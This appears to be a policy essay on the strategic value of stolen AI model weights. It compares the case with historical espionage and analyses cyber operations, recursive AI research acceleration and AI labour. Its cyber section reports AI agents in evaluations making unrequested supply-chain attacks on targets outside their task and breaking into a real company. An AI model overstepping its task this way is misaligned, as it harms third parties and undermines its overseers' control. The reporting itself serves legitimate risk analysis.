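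Economists call the ability to use knowledge obtained from others absorptive capacity. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, argued that it depends largely on the related knowledge a firm already has, so firms that do their own research get more out of other people's. A firm has to recognise that outside information is valuable, assimilate it and apply it, and a thief can fail at any of these steps. Horowitz's adoption capacity instead concerns money and the willingness to reorganise, and an air force could have both but no engineer who understood a stolen engine.

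### East Germany's spies

The best data on how theft affects a whole economy come from the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security. Between 1968 and 1989, its foreign intelligence arm logged 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information from informants in the West. Staff recorded the date, source and some keywords for each piece, then passed the material to state companies and laboratories. Companies could also request specific items. In November 1986, Wolfgang Biermann, who ran the optics firm Carl Zeiss Jena, asked for documents on the one-megabit memory chip and samples of it. In 1988, informants delivered several items that partly met his request.

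In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used these records to estimate that, without the spying, the ratio of East German to West German total factor productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War.

Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to assign each item to one or more of 16 industries, and estimated each industry's productivity in both countries. They then tested whether the productivity gap narrowed over three years in industries that had received more information, relative to their output, in the three years before. The calculation allows for each industry's usual trend, the initial gap, and the number of patents, which stands in for a country's own research. An earlier version of the paper, Glitz and Meyersson (2017), describes the method at length.

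The Stasi may have sent its spies to industries that were about to catch up anyway. Glitz and Meyersson checked this in two ways. One calculation used only the flow of information expected from informants already in place in 1970, and the other used the sudden loss of productive informants who stopped reporting. Both gave a larger effect than the main estimate. They also ran the same test on 18 other countries, whose productivity should not have depended on what the Stasi stole, and found no sign that it did.

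According to the 2017 version, West German productivity was still 2.9 times East German productivity in 1989, so East Germany stood at about 35 percent of the western level. Without the spying, at a level 13.3 percent lower, it would have stood at about 30 percent. Two decades of spying by nearly 3,000 informants thus narrowed a gap of 70 percentage points by about five. The 2017 version put the effect at only about 6 percent, or two points, so the size of the gain is much less certain than its existence.

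The spying was very cheap, though. The 2017 version values the gain at about 7.3 billion Deutsche Mark in 1988, while the foreign intelligence service's annual operating budget was 17.5 million East German Mark plus 13.5 million Deutsche Mark. Even if those figures leave out most of the cost, few government programmes return so much for their cost. The spying did not measurably slow West German productivity growth, probably because companies in the two countries seldom competed for the same customers.

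A gain of this size would matter to China but would not bring it level with the United States. A ratio that starts 13.3 percent below its actual value has to rise by about 15 percent to reach it. If Chinese output rose that much while American output stayed the same, China's net score at purchasing power parity would go from 44 to about 59 percent of America's. That is a generous assumption for one stolen model, because the East German figure covers twenty years of theft across every industry.

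#### Why the gains were larger near the frontier

Glitz and Meyersson sorted their observations into four equal groups by how far East German productivity trailed West Germany's. The table shows their estimates converted from logarithms to percentages.

| Distance behind West Germany | Fall in the productivity gap over three years from one more stolen item per million euros of output |
|---|---|
| Smallest quarter | 32% |
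| Second quarter | 12% |
| Third quarter | 6% |
| Largest quarter | 3%, not distinguishable from zero |

One more item per million euros is a large increase over the average of about 1.5. Glitz and Meyersson use absorptive capacity to explain why stolen technology helped more in industries close to the western level. Engineers in those industries had similar machines and training, so they could use a stolen process, while engineers far behind often could not. Earlier studies of ordinary research found the opposite pattern, with higher returns in industries further from the frontier.

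The first row is somewhat doubtful. The estimates do not show West Germany consistently ahead in food, oil refining and utilities, which probably make up much of the closest group, and it is odd to credit theft with closing a gap that barely existed. The remaining rows are still in the expected order, so the explanation is probably right even if the 32 percent figure is too high.

East Germany aimed most of its spying at computers and electronics, an industry where it was weak. That industry accounted for about two-thirds of the stolen items that Glitz and Meyersson could assign to an industry. West Germany's lead in it grew from 4.8 times in 1972 to 5.2 times in 1989, and the 2017 version of their paper estimates that the lead would have reached 6.6 times without the spying. That estimate probably overstates how much spying helped in electronics, because it applies the average effect of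 a stolen item to every industry, and stolen items helped much less in industries that were far behind.

The quality of the stolen material mattered more than the quantity. From 1980, Stasi staff graded part of it and called only 2.8 percent of what they graded "very valuable". Those few items account for most of the measured gain, although, surprisingly, some that the staff graded as nearly worthless also seem to have helped. A frontier model would surely belong in the top grade, so a single theft could matter even though thousands of East German thefts achieved so little.

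Theft also replaced some research. Industries that received more stolen information filed fewer patents afterwards, and the Stasi boasted of the research money it had saved. Cohen and Levinthal's argument implies that this saving was smaller than it seemed, because a firm that stops doing research gradually loses the ability to understand what it steals.

East Germany was unusually well placed to steal technology from West Germany. Its spies spoke the language and could pass as ordinary West Germans, and the two countries' industries were more alike than those of the Soviet Union and the United States, according to The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017). The article adds that China gets much of its foreign technology openly, through investment and business ties, so theft may account for less of its progress.

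### The Soviet atomic bomb

Soviet physicists were close to the frontier of their field when the first atomic secrets reached Moscow. By 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton had calculated that about ten kilograms of material would be enough for a bomb. The historian David Holloway, who wrote the standard account of the Soviet project, says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* that they and their colleagues could have built a bomb without the intelligence, though more slowly.

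The Soviet government was slow to see what it had. In October 1941 a spy in London sent Moscow a British report which concluded that an atomic bomb was feasible within a few years. The government did not act on it at first, because the German army was advancing on Moscow and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trick. Recognising the report's value took someone who could have produced some of it himself. About a year later Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who would lead the Soviet bomb project, read it and judged at once that very good physicists had written it.

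The most useful secrets came from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. He reported that plutonium made in a reactor tends to split by itself, which would make a simple bomb go off too early. Soviet scientists could not have found this out themselves, because they had no plutonium to test. Fuchs also described implosion, which squeezes the plutonium with ordinary explosives, and gave the bomb's main dimensions. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose to copy the American design because they were under pressure to work quickly.

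The Soviet Union tested its copy of the American bomb in August 1949. Without the intelligence, it could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952, according to the best estimates in Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's book. Stalin began the crash programme after Hiroshima, so espionage saved about two or three of the six or seven years it would otherwise have taken.

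The thieves still had to make the plutonium. In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get its uranium. Soviet scientists searching defeated Germany had found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a town called Neustadt, which Kurchatov thought saved a year on the first experimental reactor. Large deposits turned up in 1946, in the part of Germany that Soviet troops occupied. By 1951 the project employed over 600,000 people:

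- about 200,000 mining uranium in Eastern Europe
- more than 100,000 prospecting and mining in the Soviet Union
- over 200,000 in construction
- about 100,000 in the weapons laboratory and the production plants

Kurchatov first promised a Soviet bomb for 1947. The first production reactor had to shut down for a year, and the enrichment plant produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Holloway (2004), in *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, adds that the hurry harmed workers' health and the environment.

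The United States tested a bomb about three years after starting the Manhattan Project, while the Soviet Union took four years even with the American design. The comparison is unfair to Soviet engineers, because war had wrecked much of their country, but it shows how much work remained even with a stolen design. The Americans also had few bombs. According to Carnegie Quarterly, they had nine in 1946 and 56 in 1948, and Stalin, who knew from Fuchs how few there were, did not think the Americans could defeat him with them.

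Soviet scientists then developed the hydrogen bomb independently, by Holloway's account. The intelligence had hurried along people who could continue without it.

### IBM's computers in the Soviet bloc

In 1964 IBM announced System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. Soviet computers then came in several incompatible designs, each with little software. In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to base a new common series on IBM's design and share the work with its allies, although some of its best designers wanted to keep developing their own machines.

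Copying IBM's computers took East Germany a long time, even though its engineers had the machines to take apart. By 1970 they had acquired and reverse-engineered more than a dozen Western computers, including the System/360, according to a history that Glitz and Meyersson cite. By 1973 the Dresden company Robotron was making 80 to 100 computers a year.

Copying IBM's computers made the Soviet bloc's machines compatible with IBM's and with one another. Ministries and factories in the bloc could run the programs that thousands of Western programmers were writing for IBM's machines, and a program written in Moscow could run in Dresden. This compatibility was valuable to countries short of software, and a good domestic design would not have provided it.

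But the copiers also accepted that they would always be behind IBM. The first machines in the Soviet series appeared in the early 1970s, after IBM had announced the successor to System/360 in 1970. To stay compatible, Soviet engineers had to wait for IBM's next design, work out how it functioned, and then try to build it with worse chips and disk drives, and they never caught up. East Germany's gap in computers and electronics widened during most of these years, though that gap reflects the whole industry and not only the copied machines.

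Soviet industry generally had less success with stolen technology than East German industry did. According to The Diplomat, its acquisitions often led to "technical dead-ends rather than sustained progress". No one can know how Soviet designers would have done if their government had backed them instead, and the American lead in chips might have left them behind either way.

China could avoid the worst of this trap with a stolen model. The IBM decision tied a bloc's software to one supplier's design. Most programs that use a language model send it ordinary text, however, so engineers can replace an American model with a Chinese one without rewriting the programs from scratch.

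### American fighters and British battleships

Theft seems to have helped China least, for the effort involved, in weapons. In 2016 Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, pleaded guilty in an American court to helping hackers in China steal files on American military aircraft. Former officials had predicted disaster for years. Keith Alexander, who had led the National Security Agency, worried that cyberespionage could lead to "the greatest transfer of wealth in history".

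Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, researchers at the NATO Defense College in Rome and a Swiss university, quoted his warning in The Washington Post and replied that policymakers needn't worry so much. Their main argument is in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019). Many scholars assume that a rising state enjoys an "advantage of backwardness" because it can copy what others paid to invent. Gilli and Gilli think weapons have become too complex for this to hold.

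Counting connections gives a rough idea of why. A machine with 100 components has 4,950 pairs of components, and one with 10,000 has about 50 million. Most pairs never interfere with each other, but engineers have to discover which ones do, and much of what they learn in testing is never recorded in drawings. Small errors also do more harm than they used to. In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), a reply to a critic, Gilli and Gilli wrote that a 0.1 percent chance of failure is unacceptable in the engine of a single-engine fighter. If that were the chance on each flight, an air force with 100 such jets, each flying 200 times a year, would average 20 engine failures a year.

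Gilli and Gilli mainly compare China with imperial Germany. Britain completed the battleship Dreadnought in 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship in service about three years later. The American F-22 stealth fighter entered service in 2005. China's nearest equivalent, the J-20, followed in 2017, and the early ones used Russian engines. They note that China lagged in stealth, engines and aerospace software, and that even its older J-15 fighter had serious problems.

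This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of complexity. Germany before 1914 made more steel than Britain and had some of the world's best engineers, while China in 2005 was still a poor country. A less developed thief would have struggled to copy a battleship too. Low absorptive capacity and high complexity both predict a long delay for China, and one pair of cases can't separate their effects.

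The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) also objects that governments have export controls and anti-proliferation treaties, and that the treaties would be unnecessary if technology were hard enough to copy without them. Some of China's delay may therefore come from laws that kept it from getting tools and parts. The article adds that Gilli and Gilli pay too little attention to the arms trade, through which a state can buy what it can't make. Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh continued the debate in *Correspondence* (2019), in the journal that had published Gilli and Gilli's article.

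China has improved a great deal since then. It now flies hundreds of J-20s, and The Spectator's *The frightening advance of China’s military capabilities*, an opinion column, claims that China has caught up with or passed the West. Its main evidence is a Pakistani officer's boast about air combat against India, which is weak support for so large a claim. If the claim were true, it would undermine any prediction that China could not catch up, but it would weaken Gilli and Gilli's point about theft less, because China has also spent two decades and enormous sums on its own aircraft industry.

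### Why weights are easier to use than blueprints

A thief who steals an aircraft's design has to build a factory and then the aircraft before learning whether the design works. Model weights are already a finished product, so a thief can use them once they are loaded onto suitable chips.

An older theft more closely resembles the theft of an AI model. In the sixth century, two monks smuggled silkworm eggs from China to the Byzantine Empire. The worms produced thread and laid more eggs without anyone in Constantinople having to understand how. Silk became one of the empire's most profitable goods, though the Byzantines still needed mulberry leaves to feed the worms and weavers to work the silk.

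| Task | With a stolen aircraft design | With stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Make one that works | Years of manufacturing and testing | Load the files onto suitable chips |
| Make many more | Metal, factories and skilled labour for each | Chips and electricity for each |
| Correct a fault | Engineers who understand the design | Engineers who can retrain a model they didn't build |
| Build a successor | Nearly the whole industry that made the original | The missing data, methods and compute |

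Gilli and Gilli's argument therefore applies strongly to the last two rows but only weakly to running a stolen model. A frontier model may be more complex than a fighter jet, in the sense that nobody can fully explain how its weights produce an answer, but a thief can use it without that explanation. Complexity becomes an obstacle when the model fails, because the thief may not be able to tell a flaw from something the developer intended.

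Absorptive capacity matters for the same reason. A state with few AI engineers could get useful answers from a stolen model for a while, whereas a thief without skilled engineers could not use a stolen engine design. China's engineers could do much more with the model. The East German results suggest that a thief as close to the frontier as China gets the most out of each item it steals. But it also has less left to learn, which probably matters more in AI because China is only about six months behind.

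Of the four cases, Soviet atomic espionage is the best guide to a Chinese theft of American weights. Soviet physicists were good enough to use what they received and would have succeeded without it, so the theft saved them time. The Soviet Union was short of uranium, as China is short of chips, and spies could not supply enough of either. The case also suggests that a thief would be unwise to let stolen knowledge crowd out its own research, as partly happened in East Germany. Soviet scientists kept doing their own research and went on to build a hydrogen bomb.

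A stolen model differs from the stolen atomic bomb design in how soon it can be used and how long it stays competitive. The Soviet Union needed four years to build and test a bomb from the design, while a government with stolen weights could begin using them within days, though only on a small scale. The 1949 bomb was still a formidable weapon in 1955, but a frontier model from early 2026 was behind newer models by that autumn. In that respect a stolen model is more like IBM's System/360, which was still useful when the Soviet copies appeared but was no longer IBM's best computer.

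## When one capability could shift the whole balance

The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 added nothing to Soviet output, but it changed what the Soviet Union could do to the United States. GDP, CINC and Beckley's net score would not have reflected that change. If a frontier model is a capability of the same kind, stealing one could shift the whole balance without changing the thief's factories, population or army.

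The argument for this has three premises:

- The model gives its owner a decisive ability, one that an opponent can't make up for with more money, soldiers or steel.
- The thief has enough chips to use that ability at the scale it requires.
- The effect arrives before the victim can respond.

The argument fails if any of these three claims is false. If each independently had an even chance of being true, all three would be true one time in eight. The odds may be somewhat better than that, because a model good enough to give a decisive ability would probably also work faster and need fewer attempts.

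### What the bomb changed

In March 1945 about 280 American bombers burned much of Tokyo in one night and killed some 100,000 people. Five months later one aircraft destroyed most of Hiroshima with one bomb and killed at least 70,000. American output was much the same in both months, but far fewer aircraft now had to get through to destroy a city, and no air force could be sure of stopping every one.

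North Korea shows how militarily dangerous one capability can make a poor country. Its economy is less than a fiftieth the size of South Korea's, but its few dozen nuclear warheads make invading it extremely risky, even for the United States.

The bomb had limits, though. Between 1945 and 1949 only the United States had it, yet the Soviet Union still tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin, partly because the Americans had so few bombs. North Korea's warheads protect its government but have not made the country rich or given it control of the South. A nuclear arsenal largely determines whether anyone dares to invade, but trade, alliances and influence depend on a country's other strengths.

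A stolen model also resembles the Soviet bomb of 1949 more than the American bomb of 1945, because the thief gains something its rival already has. The Soviet bomb ended the American monopoly, and with it the prospect that the United States could threaten a nuclear strike without fearing one in return, but it didn't make the Soviet Union dominant. Similarly, if sole possession of a model would have given the United States a decisive advantage, the largest effect of the theft might be to remove that advantage. China would gain a decisive advantage of its own only if it used the model sooner or better, or if the United States were much more vulnerable to it.

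A defender may be able to use its own copy of a model to block what the attacker's copy does, whereas a second atomic bomb does nothing to stop the first from exploding.

### Offensive cyber operations

A thief with a few machines could use a stolen model to start searching a rival's software for flaws within days, but it is doubtful that this ability would be decisive.

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest on its scale. Later that month the UK's AI Security Institute reported tests of a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 percent of simulated runs, the model carried out a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they get from someone else, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and their targets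 were outside the task. Because the tests measured what the model did unprompted in a simulation, they are only an indirect guide to what a government could do with it on purpose.

In July, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 agents joined the attack, far fewer than the hundreds of thousands of copies that China could run. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards.

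In April, Lohn told the congressional commission about a Chinese attacker who linked around twenty AI models, each with its own job, and used them against real victims. The tools were ordinary, but the AI could try a great many approaches. He thinks this threatens the principle behind most cyber defence, which is to stack imperfect barriers so that an intruder is unlikely to get past all of them.

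Suppose a network has five barriers, and any one method of attack has a 10 percent chance of getting past each. An intruder who tries one method per barrier gets past all five about once in 100,000 attempts. An intruder who can try 20 independent methods at each barrier gets past a given barrier 88 percent of the time and all five about 52 percent of the time. These figures assume that nobody notices the failed attempts, which favors the attacker because security teams look for them.

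#### When the defender has the same model

After a theft, the victim can search its own software for the flaws that the thief will find, and with seven times the compute it can search more thoroughly. But it must also repair those flaws, and Lohn considers installing a repair harder than writing one. Operators can't easily shut down some systems, and repairs occasionally crash computers. Attackers can also study a published repair to find the flaw it fixes, then attack whoever hasn't installed it.

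Suppose the thief's copy finds 100 flaws in a power company's software, and the company has already run the same model on it.

| Flaws the company finds first | Share of those it repairs in time | Flaws still open |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 60% | 46 |
| 100 | 60% | 40 |
| 90 | 95% | 15 |
| 100 | 95% | 5 |

Finding the last ten flaws helps much less than installing repairs faster. Even the five flaws in the last row might be enough, since an attacker may need only one. So a model as good as the attacker's doesn't guarantee a successful defence, and the outcome depends heavily on the slow work of updating old machines.

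An American power company also doesn't get access to a model just because the American government has it. Developers now hold back their most dangerous models, or give them to a limited group first. If someone stole one of these, the thief and the developer would have it, but most hospitals and water companies would not. Lohn wants developers to give defenders early access, as Anthropic has done through Project Glasswing. He also suggests that the usual 90 days between privately reporting a flaw and publishing it may be too short when someone uses a model to report thousands at once. Some volunteers who maintain widely used software have already stopped offering rewards for reported flaws because they couldn't handle the number of reports.

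He thinks it isn't yet clear whether attackers or defenders gain more. He said in April that a large AI boost to Chinese hacking was still more hypothetical than real. The Hugging Face attack has since made such a boost more plausible, though it hit one company and didn't affect the country's power grid or armed forces.

#### How much a cyberattack could decide

Chinese hackers had already broken into American critical infrastructure before models like Astra existed, in the campaign Western officials call Volt Typhoon. A stolen model would let them break into more systems, more quickly. If this delayed American ships or disrupted their supply in the opening weeks of a war over Taiwan, it might noticeably raise China's chance of winning.

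Outside a war, a cyberattack would be much less useful. Engineers eventually restore the systems an attacker disables, and an attack reveals the access that made it possible. The United States could also retaliate, with its own copy of the model or with missiles. To be decisive in the way the atomic bomb was, a cyberattack would have to leave the victim unable to strike back. It would have to reach nuclear forces such as submarines at sea, which exchange very little data with anyone. I think this is unlikely, but a government that feared it might still behave dangerously.

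### AI that speeds up AI research

Stolen weights normally lose their advantage within months. The best reason to expect a more lasting advantage is that a better model may help its owner build the next one. The *Technical primer* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), published on 30 November 2026, describes how more capable AI can do more research, which can produce more capable AI. People often call the fully automated version of this loop recursive self-improvement. AISI adds that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

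If the loop is strong, a thief gains faster progress as well as a better model, and a small lead could grow very large.

#### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed scenario of such a theft. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, has a model, Agent-2, that lets it improve its algorithms three times as fast as its researchers could alone. China has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute, and its leading company, DeepCent, is about six months behind. Chinese hackers expect only one chance, because OpenBrain will detect the theft and improve its security. China's leaders therefore have to choose between stealing an earlier model and waiting for a better one. They wait, and steal Agent-2 in February 2027.

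The United States notices almost immediately and tries to sabotage DeepCent with cyberattacks. By then China has put 40 percent of its AI compute in one protected site with no outside connections, and the attacks do little damage. Both countries move forces around Taiwan.

By August DeepCent has deployed the stolen model and trained it further, but it is still progressing at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less compute. At this point in the scenario, China has 10 percent of the world's compute and American companies have 70 percent, including OpenBrain's 20 percent. The national shares nearly match Epoch AI's estimate for October 2026.

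DeepCent has cut its lag from six months to two, but the lag now amounts to much more research. OpenBrain's models made its algorithmic research 10 times faster in June and 25 times faster in August, so two months of its work equals between 20 and 50 months of research by people alone. In early 2026, when AI made research only 1.5 times faster, a six-month lag equaled about nine months of human research. DeepCent's models made its research only 10 times faster in August, so the gap is likely to grow.

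The theft therefore keeps China competitive but doesn't put it ahead, in a scenario that assumes a very strong feedback loop. Russia does worse. It fails to steal the weights, and the algorithmic secrets its spies obtain are of little use because it has no large AI project of its own.

Kokotajlo and colleagues present this as one possible future. They think progress in 2027 could be about five times faster or slower than they describe, and in July 2025 they pushed back their median forecast for a superhuman coder by a year and a half.

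#### How much AI already speeds up AI research

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that "leads" means Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90 percent of the work, Claude at least does large chunks under close direction, but it does not work entirely by itself in any measured area. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

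These figures measure who does the work, and AI could take over work from people without the work getting much faster. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the main constraint at Anthropic. If writing code takes 40 percent of a project's time, writing it instantly would speed up the project by only two-thirds.

OpenAI published comparable measurements on 18 November in *Research acceleration* (2026). Its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. The rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI warned that part of the rise may come from which tasks researchers choose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial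 ya completan casi la* (2026).

In the same account, the researchers responsible for the main stage of GPT-6 Astra's training credited every central idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the report, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding assistant, and one credited the assistant with key insights. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for its ability to improve AI, according to The Random Archivist in the personal blog *2027*.

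The evidence on overall speed comes mainly from Anthropic. In its August risk report, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the research was twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

METR then spent 11 weeks inside the company and published its assessment in November. According to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports a range of 1.3 to 3 for the speed-up and METR's best guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it.

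METR's estimate doesn't quite contradict Anthropic's. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80 percent of the gain, then AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast, just short of a doubling. Both numbers are too uncertain for that difference to matter much. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind the 80 percent figure, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

Linch (2026) points out in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that research must speed up more than overall progress does, because AI assistance doesn't directly give a company more chips or data. If algorithms account for about half of progress, as *AI 2027* assumes, AI would have to make algorithmic improvement 2.6 times as fast to make overall progress 1.8 times as fast.

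#### Does a head start grow or fade?

A doubled pace is not the same as a loop that sustains itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the supply of chips and researchers stopped growing. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI builds from many tests, and multiply three quantities:

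strength of the loop = algorithmic progress per unit of research effort × gain in research effort per index point × index points gained from better algorithms

They put the first quantity at about 1 and the third at about 6.5, so the loop sustains itself, with a strength above 1, if each extra index point makes research at least 15 percent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure from Anthropic engineers' claim that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points over the previous year or so, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9 percent per point. That makes the strength of the loop about 0.6. The researchers think the engineers probably overstated their gains, which would make the loop weaker still. But they also think the gain per point is rising, so the loop could sustain itself before long.

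Whether the strength is 0.6 or above 1 matters a great deal to a thief. In this model, a one-off jump in algorithms grows if the strength is above 1 and gradually fades if it is below 1, because ideas then get harder to find faster than better AI can make up for.

The 9 percent figure also gives a rough estimate of how much a theft would help Chinese research now. Suppose the stolen model is 7 points better than China's own, which is about six months of progress at the pace Epoch AI has measured since 2024. It would make research 1.83 times as productive at first, and the advantage would shrink to nothing over six months as Chinese models caught up. The average gain over that period would be about 37 percent, or 2.2 extra months of work on algorithms. If algorithms account for half of progress, Chinese developers would end up about one month further ahead than without the theft, which is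 useful but far from decisive.

This may overstate the thief's gain, because running the stolen model uses chips that researchers also need for experiments. Better algorithms may also need more chips to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the second problem with an extreme case, in which capability equals compute multiplied by whichever is smaller, compute or algorithmic efficiency. If two countries both have an efficiency of 10, but one has 1 unit of compute and the other has 7, their capabilities are 1 and 49, a 49-fold gap. Under the usual assumption, which multiplies compute by efficiency, they would be 10 and 70, a sevenfold gap. Cunningham and colleagues don't claim that the extreme case is true, but they suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they had so many chips.

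The calculation could also be too low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's report as showing no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, and says that a naive extrapolation leaves less than a year before AI can fully automate its own improvement. If he is right, a model stolen in late 2027 could be far more valuable than one stolen now. But once AI can sustain its own improvement, the gap between the leader and everyone else tends to widen, and the United States would still have far more chips. A theft at that point might keep China from falling hopelessly behind, which would greatly affect the balance of power even if China never took the lead.

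### AI as a workforce

A model that could do most office work as well as a person would let a state expand its workforce by adding chips. The model's value would then depend on how many copies the state could run.

A tenth of Chinese compute could do about as much long, complicated work as 1.3 million people, and a tenth of American compute as much as 9.7 million. China has about 734 million workers and the United States about 163 million. With buildings and machines unchanged, and wages making up about 60 percent of national income, a standard economic formula gives

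output after ÷ output before = (1 + extra workers ÷ existing workers)^0.6

| Compute used | China's extra workers | Gain in Chinese output | America's extra workers | Gain in American output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 1.3 million | 0.1% | 9.7 million | 3.5% |
| All | 13 million | 1.1% | 97 million | 32% |

Nobody would give all their chips to one job, but the second row also fits other cases. World compute is growing so fast that a tenth of it in two years will roughly equal all of today's. The row also applies if each copy does as much as ten average workers, which is plausible for a model that works faster than people do.

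In the second row, the two countries have the same model and China still falls behind. Its net score at purchasing power parity drops from 44 to 26 percent of America's. Without the theft, if Chinese models couldn't do the work at all, it would drop to 25 percent. The theft adds less than one percentage point because the model's usefulness depends on the chips available to run it.

The American advantage could be smaller for several reasons. China could assign its copies to the most valuable work, such as designing chips and weapons. A stolen model that could also control robots would suit China's heavily automated factories, although each robot would need its own computing power. The formula also assumes that American offices could absorb 97 million extra workers without running out of work for them, so it almost certainly overstates the American gain.

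So far the economic effects have been hard to find. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported no effect from AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise output by 0.8 percent over the next three. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI may improve fastest at work that a computer can check, such as code and mathematics, while remaining mediocre at the less tidy work that makes up most of the economy. In that case the research loop could speed up dramatically before the economy does.

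### When one component would carry the whole

Some experts doubt that any decisive breakthrough is near. In 2025 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argued that the limits of current AI made superintelligence unlikely in the near term, according to AllMind's summary of their essay, *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*. They wanted the United States to stop pursuing superintelligence and instead spread the AI it already had through government and industry, as they thought China was doing.

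Evidence from 2026 has weakened the first half of their argument. AI now does a large share of the work of building AI and may have nearly doubled the pace of that work. Their emphasis on adoption has held up better, since AI capability has risen quickly while most firms report little effect on their results.

Jon Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, complains that definitions of artificial general intelligence range from matching people at economically useful tasks to creating a new form of superhuman life. The word "decisive" has the same problem. It is hard to test whether a model would be decisive without specifying what it would let one state do to another and why the other state couldn't stop it.

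With those details filled in, a stolen model could shift the whole balance if four conditions held:

- The thief could use it to do something that an opponent with the same model could not prevent or undo.
- A tenth of the world's compute would be enough.
- The people who would use it had prepared beforehand, so that they needed weeks rather than years to put it to work.
- The result would last after the model was obsolete.

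Cyber operations come closest to meeting the conditions about compute and preparation, because hackers need few chips and already have their targets. They probably fail the other two conditions, unless an attack came at the start of a war that China then won quickly. In that case the captured territory would be the lasting result. A self-sustaining research loop could also produce a lasting result, but it needs a great deal of compute, which favours the United States.

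The most worrying possibility is that China could use a stolen model to attack American compute instead of competing with it. To leave the two countries level in compute, an attack would have to disable about 86 percent of American capacity, and keep it disabled long enough for China to get ahead. That would be extraordinarily difficult, and Washington might well treat it as an act of war. In *AI 2027* the United States tries a smaller attack of this kind against DeepCent and fails because the Chinese site has no outside connections. American companies would find it harder to isolate their data centres, because most have to stay online to serve customers.

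## Sputnik, the missile gap and the perceived balance

A theft that does little to either country's economy or armed forces could still change how governments behave if it changes the perceived balance, meaning what governments and publics believe about the distribution of power. In *The Elusive Balance* (1993), the political scientist William Wohlforth studied Soviet and American perceptions between 1945 and 1989 and concluded that these beliefs explain much that a count of resources can't.

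Wohlforth starts from the fact that leaders cannot see the true balance of power. They base their decisions on intelligence reports, speeches, newspapers and a few vivid events. In his account, tension rose when Soviet leaders thought their power had grown and expected concessions to match, while American leaders saw no reason to make any. Each side then tested the other until both accepted roughly the same picture of the balance. Gideon Rose's *Neoclassical Realism and Theories of Foreign Policy* reviewed Wohlforth's book alongside four others and placed it in a wider school. Members of that school hold that a country's resources set the broad limits of its foreign policy, but affect particular decisions only through what leaders believe.

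This argument can easily become circular. A historian who infers from Khrushchev's threats that he felt strong can't then use that feeling to explain the threats. The late 1950s allow a better test, because governments have since released both what their analysts believed about Soviet missiles and how many the Soviet Union had.

### What Sputnik showed

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which weighed 84 kilograms. Six weeks earlier the Soviet government had announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a warhead from one continent to another. The same type of rocket, which Americans called the SS-6, put Sputnik into orbit. The launch proved that the rocket was powerful enough to reach the United States.

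Sputnik did not prove that the Soviet Union could hit a target in the United States or build long-range missiles in large numbers, and the SS-6, the missile that launched it, was a poor weapon. Parkinson and Potter (1975) explain in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history, that the SS-6 burned a very cold fuel mixture that crews could not leave in the missile for long, and that each launch site needed an enormous amount of equipment. The rocket's size made it excellent for space launches but awkward as a missile.

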